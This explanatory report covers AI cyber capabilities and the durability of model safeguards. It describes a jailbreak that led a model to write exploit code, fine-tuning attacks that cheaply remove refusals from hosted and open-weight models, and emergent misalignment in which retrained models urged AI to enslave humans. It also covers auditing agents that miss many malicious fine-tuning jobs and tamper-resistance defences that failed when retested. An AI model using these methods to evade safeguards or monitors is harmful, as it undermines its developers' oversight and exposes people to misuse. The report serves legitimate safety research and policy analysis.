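On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)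 describes the order as an escalation in the use of such controls.

The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company believed the reason was a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the jailbreak to researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. Their prompts got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

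Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

If those tests are right, the marginal risk from the jailbreak was close to zero, and the order deprived users of a product while doing little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a financial interest in putting the product back on sale. The UK institute's partial success also gave some grounds for concern about Fable's safeguards, although it involved a different jailbreak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards and, according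 to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable, the version with more safeguards, returned to the public worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for the other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad.

Anthropic also made changes to get the models back. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding. It promised the government earlier access to new models, and began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak scores zero if it gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score zero. The same jailbreak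 scores lower as other companies' models improve, because it is compared with the tools available at the time.

The shutdown showed that users of a hosted model depend on the government of the host's country as well as on the host. A foreign company that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model overnight through no fault of its own.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had reported more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software, according to Anthropic's update on the first weeks, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Most partners' repairs are not public, so outsiders can't tell how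 many of the 10,000 flaws they have fixed.

Anthropic publishes much more about the open-source programs it scans itself. Claude models flag possible flaws, and outside security firms check some of them and write reports for the maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after a program. Other possible flaws go to maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Openwall (2026), a security project with a public mailing list, preserved the May counts from Anthropic's dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November counts.

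| | 22 May 2026 | About 1 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidates found** | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| **Patched, by the dashboard's total** | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| **Marked fixed in the public ledger** | – | 202 | 217 |

The lower count of fixes became the best known. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck had reviewed Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings reported or due to be reported, and found only 217 entries marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) added that 1,654 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419. Since September, Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more candidates, while the ledger had gained 15 fixes.

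Over the same two months, the dashboard's total rose by 208. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in September. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he suspected that AI had helped compile the ledger and that people had not checked it enough. Slow updates could also explain part of the mismatch, since Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice by then. Anthropic has had to correct the dashboard too, and three of its totals fell in November because the company stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

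Even the higher total is only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to maintainers. It is less than 2 per cent of all candidates, but that comparison is unfair because nobody had yet checked most of them. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's figures and concluded that part of the criticism was valid and part was based on a misreading. The ledger also omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, so it does not cover the whole project.

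The quality of the findings is also disputed. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs that had already been reported and others that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Where Garrity could compare severity ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of flaws high or critical, but maintainers agreed for only 51.3 per cent. The maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five reports from Mythos, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a security flaw.

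### Whether a head start helps if repairs lag

A head start protects people only if a patch reaches their machines before an attacker finds the same flaw. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within six to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. As of the November count, about 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch, and some 30,000 candidate flaws had not reached a maintainer.

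Finding flaws has become much easier, but repairing them still takes skilled people. Serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw, then attack anyone who has not updated. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations expected attackers using AI to overwhelm many defenders in the near term.

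AI can write patches too, but not yet dependably. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws, under the looser safeguards each company gives vetted users. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program worked, and few succeeded. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The six cases were hard and Mythos was not tested, so results might be better for simpler repairs or newer models.

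Organisations that own their code can patch it faster because they don't have to go through volunteers. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the open-source total after seven months. So a defender's staff and control over the code may matter more than access to the best model.

The head start has done some good, since attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws against anyone who has installed the patches. It has helped large companies with their own security teams most and volunteer projects least, though many of those companies also rely on the volunteers' software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes $35 million in credits for open-source security, announced in August and intended partly for patching. The credits pay for more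 use of Claude, but the projects are short of maintainers' time.

### Who was inside the circle

In April, Anthropic named 11 partners, all with headquarters in the United States, but not the other 40 or so. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but did not name the organisations or countries, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists the South Korean firms Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom as reported members, along with NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency. None of the members named by Anthropic or Analytics Insight is based in a lower-income country.

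Anthropic chose organisations whose failure would do the most damage. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it favours large suppliers over a small country's hospitals or electricity company. Influence may also have mattered, since Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access.

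Organizations without access to Mythos still benefit when a partner or maintainer fixes software they use. One of the flaws on Anthropic's public list was in DHIS2, free software that health ministries in many lower-income countries use to manage their data. A ministry that installs the update gets the protection, but it cannot use Mythos to search for flaws in systems it has built itself.

Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. In August, it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a separate product that lists flaws and suggests repairs. Customers cannot give the model other instructions, so they have little opportunity to use it for attacks. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the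 Hard Part* that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck.

OpenAI took a similar approach. By early June it was already vetting individual researchers as well as organisations for access to models that could speed up their defensive work, while Anthropic had no date for a formal application scheme for Mythos. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, gives approved users a general model with looser safeguards. The company also began testing a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with selected users, and worked with partners to repair flaws through Project Daybreak. Both companies decide which defenders can use their strongest hacking tools.

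## Retraining a model on the provider's servers: OpenAI's fine-tuning service

Hosted fine-tuning lets customers change a model by retraining a copy of it on their own examples. The security teams that Anthropic and OpenAI vet can send requests to a model, but vetting alone does not let them change it this way. In August 2023, OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which many commercial products used at the time. By October, researchers had used the service to remove most of the model's refusals for less than 20 cents. OpenAI is now closing the service.

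### What the customer sends and what the provider keeps

The customer prepares a text file in which each line holds a request and the answer the model should give. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads the file, chooses a model and starts the job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI stores the file and the altered weights, including copies from the last three passes through the examples. The customer can query the new model by name, like any other, but never receives the weights.

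Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to each target answer. The software does this by reducing the loss, which is the sum of −log(p) over all the examples, where p is the probability of the target answer. An answer with a probability of 1 per cent adds 4.6 to the loss, while one with a probability of 50 per cent adds 0.7. The software calculates the loss the same way whether the target answer is a polite reply to a customer or instructions for a fraud.

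Reinforcement fine-tuning uses a grader, a program that scores answers, instead of example answers for the model to imitate. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the customer supplies the grader and a set of requests. The model produces several answers to each request, the grader scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. This suits tasks where a good answer is easier to check than to write. For example, an insurer could reward a model for choosing the same claim code as its experienced staff. OpenAI offered this method only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model.

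Businesses mostly want fine-tuning for narrow, repetitive work. OpenAI recommends it for sorting text into categories, nuanced translation, producing a fixed format and correcting a model that keeps misreading its instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) also presents customisation as a way to get faster and cheaper answers. Customers can also train a small model on a large model's answers to one kind of request (distillation), and the small model may then do that task about as well for less money.

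### Ten examples and less than 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how OpenAI's fine-tuning service affected a model's refusals. They used it to train GPT-3.5 Turbo for five passes on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. They did the same on their own machines with a small version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta.

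They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the table gives the share that received a 5. It includes results for models fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary requests and answers, to imitate a customer with no bad intentions.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
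|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10 harmful examples** | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| **100 harmful examples** | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| **Alpaca (harmless)** | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| **Dolly (harmless)** | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each test used its own standing instructions to the model.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples did nearly as much damage as 100. The retrained model also answered harmful requests unlike those in the training file, so it had not just memorised ten bad answers. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model, despite the enormous effort OpenAI and Meta had put into it.

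The results for harmless data matter to many more customers. Qi and colleagues suggest that harmless data may weaken safety because new training overwrites some of what the model learned in safety training, or because practice at being helpful works against its tendency to refuse. In their tests on Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes made the loss of safety worse. They imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high-school students and trusts the original safety training to hold. The company would have no reason to test whether its tutor now answers questions about making malware.

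A provider can reduce the damage by adding its own examples of refusals to the customer's file. In the model trained on 100 harmful examples, mixing in 100 of these lowered the rate of the most harmful kind of answer from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent. In the model trained on Alpaca, 500 lowered it from 31.8 to 19.7 per cent, and 1,000 did no better. The added examples did not fully restore the original model's safety. A host can make them compulsory, but a person fine-tuning downloaded weights can leave them out.

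Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing. The service already screened training files at that time, but it let all 100 harmful examples through. OpenAI later tightened its checks, though it is unclear how much the paper contributed to this. By 2025, OpenAI was rejecting some training files and testing retrained models before customers could use them.

### Insecure code and harmful answers on unrelated subjects

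These experiments damaged the model's refusals. In February 2025 another group reported that narrow training could also make a model volunteer harmful answers to innocent questions. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The group fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

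The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as Betley and colleagues expected, but it also gave harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. These included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer. Across eight open-ended questions, 20 per cent of the retrained model's answers were misaligned (at odds with what its developer intended), compared with none of the original model's. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50 per cent. They call this emergent misalignment.

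They ran three comparisons to find the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code models mostly still refused openly harmful requests.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it, for example to teach a class, did not develop the problem either.

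The last comparison is the most informative because the code was identical. It suggests the model learned something about the character of an assistant that would secretly give its user bad code, then answered other questions in that character.

Later work supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found that training on tasks such as insecure code strengthened an internal feature associated with toxic characters, which then became active on unrelated questions. Other researchers produced the effect in models from several companies, at rates of up to 40 per cent, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training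 therefore seems to build partly on tendencies the model already has.

How often this happens to real customers is less clear. Most of the experiments used data written by other AI models, and in one of the OpenAI group's tests, misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75 per cent of the examples. Some further training on harmless examples greatly reduced the misalignment. Betley and colleagues also caution that a model's answers to their test questions may not predict real harm. But a company that trains a model on its own programmers' unreviewed code could plausibly make it mildly misaligned without knowing. Stopping training early doesn't look like a reliable remedy, since Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well with less misalignment.

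### The provider's defences, from sign-up to use

A host can intervene at four points: when a customer signs up, when the training file arrives, when training ends and when people use the fine-tuned model.

The check at sign-up was weak in 2023. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, noted in a policy brief that the service was publicly available, so an attacker needed little more than an account. OpenAI has since restricted the service to existing customers as it closes it down. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it in July. This keeps out an attacker who opens a new account, but not one who steals an established customer's API key.

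The provider then screens the training file. Microsoft, which has offered fine-tuning of OpenAI's models on its own cloud, rejects a file if it finds harmful content above a set severity, tells the customer which categories of harmful content it found and charges nothing for the failed job. How much a screen catches depends on the classifier. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's general moderation tool, which flagged 17 per cent of the requests and 21 per cent of the answers. GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, flagged every example. A better screen was therefore already possible, but it would have required running a large model over everything customers upload, which may include confidential records.

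Stricter screening also blocks legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the service had rejected a file as unsafe for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. The customer said the same file had worked with GPT-3.5 and that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in it, even at a very sensitive setting. Outsiders can't check the file, but if the account is right, OpenAI's screening had become stricter for newer models and customers couldn't see why it rejected a file.

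After training, the provider can test the new model before releasing it to the customer. Microsoft does this automatically with a set of harmful requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models. These tests sometimes give wrong results too. In another forum post, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model had failed although an earlier one, trained on the same data with the same settings, had passed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem.

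Researchers have nonetheless got harmful training past OpenAI's screening. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used eight such attacks to test a more thorough check, with Claude Sonnet 4 acting as an auditor. To investigate a job, the auditor could read the training file, question the model before and after training, run a standard safety test and write programs. It then scored the job's risk from 0 to 10. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of the eight malicious models and each of five models with harmless training.

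The provider has to choose the score at which it blocks a job. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest customers. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that would have led to a block at each accepted level of false alarms.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard safety test only** | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
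| **Training file only** | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| **Training file and questions to both models** | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| **All tools** | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| **Training file and questions, with a final auditor reviewing ten audits** | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The standard safety test, the kind of check a provider can most easily automate, did badly on its own because some of the malicious models look fairly safe until someone questions them in a particular way. The auditor did best when it could form a suspicion from the training file and then test it, but even then it missed over 40 per cent of malicious models at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Egler and colleagues accept that attackers could still often evade detection.

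Those rates would also cause problems on a busy service. If a provider received 10,000 jobs a month and 20 were malicious, it would catch about 11 of them and wrongly block about 100 honest customers. The 1 per cent figure is rough, because it comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless datasets. Some of the alarms also had a basis. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little available text, had begun to answer some harmful requests, though not very coherently. This was the same accidental loss of safeguards that Qi and colleagues described. A provider might reasonably warn such a customer instead of banning them.

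The provider can still act once people start using the model. OpenAI can block individual users of a customer's product, currently for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, and the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations. Egler and colleagues did not test this kind of monitoring, so the 56.2 per cent figure describes only one of the measures a host could use. However, a retrained model is harder to monitor than the original because the provider can no longer count on it to refuse harmful requests.

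Stanford HAI's brief argued that fine-tuning APIs bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That was fair in 2023, when fine-tuning on ten examples removed most refusals and the screening caught nothing. But a host that discovers a malicious model can delete it, and the attacker has no copy.

### Who still offers fine-tuning

OpenAI will accept its last self-service fine-tuning jobs from active customers on or shortly before 6 January 2027. On 14 January, it will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, along with customers' retrained copies. A business that trains a copy of GPT-4.1 just before the deadline will be able to use it for about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning appears to have ended already, since OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and its retrained copies to shut down on 23 October 2026.

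Sawers (2026), writing on the blog of the software company Tessl, links the closure to the progress of general models, which now do many specialised tasks from instructions alone. This is plausible because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a customer may get better results by writing careful instructions for a current model than by retraining an old one.

Other leading developers have offered fine-tuning mostly through cloud companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed the services available in late 2025. Anthropic's and Google's terms may have changed since.

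| Service | Models customers can retrain | Date and terms |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | December 2026; active existing customers only, closing in January |
| **Anthropic, through Amazon Bedrock** | Claude 3 Haiku | Late 2025; safety measures in place |
| **Google, through Vertex AI** | Five Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late 2025; safety measures in place |
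| **Microsoft Foundry** | Open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b | May 2026; these two in public preview |
| **Thinking Machines' Tinker** | Open-weight models, including its own Inkling | November 2026; customers can download the result |

Google stands out in this list because it let customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, its leading model at the time. Anthropic offered only a small, old model, and OpenAI did not offer supervised fine-tuning for GPT-5. This suggests that a customer who wants to retrain a very capable model increasingly has to start from open weights, which Microsoft's service also allows.

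### Tinker, where customers can take the weights away

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, launched the fine-tuning service Tinker in October 2025. Customers write a short program that controls the training, and Tinker finds the chips, schedules the work and saves the results, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). They can retrain open-weight models as large as a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, which few could run on their own hardware. In July 2026 the company added its own model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company had published Inkling's full weights on Hugging Face at the same time and was concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

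The main difference from OpenAI's service is that Tinker's customers can keep the altered weights after training. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export them, run them on other machines or publish them on Hugging Face. Customers can export a complete model or a small file of changes to use with the original. A company that exports its model will still have it if Tinker closes, whereas OpenAI's customers will be left with only their training files.

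During training, Thinking Machines has much the same powers as any host. Its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows it to inspect customers' data and use of the service, by software or by hand, and to suspend anyone who breaks its rules. The terms do not require it to monitor customers, so they do not show how much monitoring it does. The company also promises not to train its own models on customers' data. Customers usually have 30 days to collect stored weights after an account is closed, but the company does not have to allow this if it closed the account for breaking the rules.

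Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the provider loses those powers. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers modified versions of its models, but the company cannot see whether anyone obeys it. Screening therefore has to happen before the download, and the audit results above suggest that it would miss many determined attackers.

The original weights are already public, which limits the risk Tinker adds. An attacker whom Tinker turns away can retrain the same model on rented chips. Tinker mainly saves an attacker the cost and trouble of setting up the training, which matters most for the largest models. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats hosted fine-tuning as one possible stage before publishing a model, along with monitored API access and vetted access for defenders. That order makes sense only if the developer withholds the weights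 during the earlier stages, but Inkling's weights and the fine-tuning service were available together.

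## Removing safeguards from downloaded weights, and attempts to make them last

Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it as Tinker's customers do, but without a provider to check the training data. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used fine-tuning to remove nearly all refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, which had 70 billion weights. They used a single graphics chip and spent less than $200 in total on the training examples and chip rental.

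| | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Retrained copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests refused, out of 783** | 744 (95%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| **Score on exam questions in many subjects** | 62% | 63% |
| **Score on a test of common sense** | 82% | 83% |

The retrained copy was as capable as the original. It also complied with most further requests about copyright, which the training examples had not covered. Retraining was much more effective than a simple jailbreak prompt. With the prompt, the original models still refused 35 to 55 per cent of another set of harmful requests, while the retrained copies of the smallest and largest versions refused none.

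Lermen and colleagues kept their altered weights, training data and exact method private, but the cost of removing safeguards still fell quickly. *Badllama 3* (2024) reported removing the safety training from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and from the 8-billion-weight version in five minutes for less than 50 cents. The changes fitted in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone could add to their own copy of the model.

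### Newer models and the copies in circulation

Newer models have not held up much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 40 combinations of settings for each model and attack, as a patient attacker might. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully and were more specific and convincing. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it.

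The researchers counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a general-knowledge test. Without this rule, the results would have exaggerated the danger. When they pushed one Qwen model to comply as fully as possible, its general score fell from 59 to 18 per cent, so it would have agreed to almost any request but been little help. The 21 models each had at most about 8 billion weights. In shorter tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 0.93, so size alone did not protect them. The study did not include the largest open models of late 2026.

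Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to alter one themselves. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that by November 2026, other people had published such versions of nine of the ten models it studied. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Other users had made 8,164 compressed copies of these, mostly to run on ordinary computers. The copies remain even if Hugging Face deletes the original.

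The supply grew faster after a tool released in late 2025 automated the work. People published about 89 new originals a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. These figures count download pages, and several pages can hold the same weights. An AI classifier sorted the pages and made some errors. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) earlier counted 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. It used a different definition, so the two totals don't show a trend.

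The supply of altered models is also a poor measure of harm. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them, such as tools for fraud or writing malware, as openly malicious. The rest could serve honest or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the most common type, and 16 per cent were cybersecurity tools. A security tester whose work Fable's classifiers block has a legitimate reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. About 41 per cent of the altered models and copies had between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them easy to run but much less capable than the best open models.

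### Why removal costs so little

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict a very large amount of text. If the text includes chemistry papers and discussions of software flaws, the weights store some of that information. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples and leaves most of the stored knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain.

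An attacker therefore doesn't have to teach the model any chemistry, only to reverse a fairly small change in its behaviour. This explains why the retrained Llama 2-Chat scored as well as before on general tests, and why training on a few examples can change the model's responses on many subjects. It also suggests two ways to make a safeguard last. A developer can try to make the change harder to reverse, or keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model.

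### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, took the first approach with a method called TAR. They began with Llama 3 8B and trained it to do badly on questions about a dangerous subject. Then, in each of 750 rounds, their software simulated attackers who fine-tuned the model to restore the knowledge, and measured how well the attacks had worked. It adjusted the starting weights to make such attacks less successful, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. In simplified form, the training minimised

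a × (success of the simulated attacks) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities),

where the developer chooses a and b. A larger a gives more protection but usually costs more general ability.

They then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks for each subject, mostly of 500 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). They measured the results with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on specialist knowledge related to weapons and hacking. The questions cover facts close to the most dangerous ones, but not the most dangerous facts themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent.

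| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WMDP score, original model** | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| **WMDP score after TAR** | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| **WMDP score after TAR and the attacks, on average** | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| **General knowledge, original model** | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| **General knowledge after TAR** | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

The best earlier method left the biology score at 61.3 per cent after the same attacks, so TAR looked like a large improvement. But TAR lowered the model's score for general knowledge by 7 to 13 percentage points, a loss that few companies would accept in a product.

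The protection was also weaker than it looked. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the biology version of TAR. Using the original code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each, with different random numbers. The most successful run of each attack brought the score above 60 per cent, close to that of the undefended model. An attacker needs only one success, so an average over many attacks can make a weak defence look strong. RepNoise, another defence, also failed when they repeated its developers' own attacks.

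The retest also showed that the defences had hidden the dangerous knowledge without removing it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on ordinary biology text that did not cover the dangerous subjects and so could not have taught them, yet the model's score on those subjects largely recovered. With RepNoise, 100 harmless questions and answers were enough to restore much of the model's tendency to answer harmful requests. In an earlier version of TAR, just putting the questions in a chat format raised the score from about 25 to over 45 per cent.

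Both teams describe limits to such defences, but the retesting team argues that developers should state them much more exactly. It compares safeguards to safes, for which one common rating certifies only that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A model developer could likewise state which attacks a safeguard survived, and for how long.

Hossain and colleagues later tested seven defences, including TAR, on three models and found that none withstood their full set of attacks. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and made no difference on the other two. Some defences did better against a much weaker attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2 per cent of the training examples were harmful. When the researchers tuned one defence against this attack, a Qwen model's harm score rose to only 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the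 defence. Such a defence could protect an honest company whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, even if it would not stop a determined attacker.

### Leaving the knowledge out: *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried the second approach and filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text, to compare models that differed only in their data and safeguards.

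The filter had two stages:

- First, the team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. Software searched every training document for these terms and passed any document with fewer than two. More than 90 per cent passed.
- A small classifier then examined the remaining documents and removed those whose content looked dangerous. A newspaper report on a flu outbreak might contain several listed terms, for example, but the classifier could still keep it.

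The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the first filtering stage, about 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training stage. A lighter version used the classifier in a shorter final training stage, reducing the share of documents removed from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, so the extra computing would not deter a large developer.

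O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one, and with unfiltered models that they had protected after pretraining. For protection they mainly used circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. They tested all the models on the WMDP biology questions, on which always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. To correct this flaw, they first dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a second format in which the model assessed each answer separately. In the second format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

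The filtering did not visibly lower scores on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. But the models were small, and standard tests could miss subtler damage from removing 8 per cent of the documents.

The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions unchanged. TAR had failed this kind of test, so passing it is good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out.

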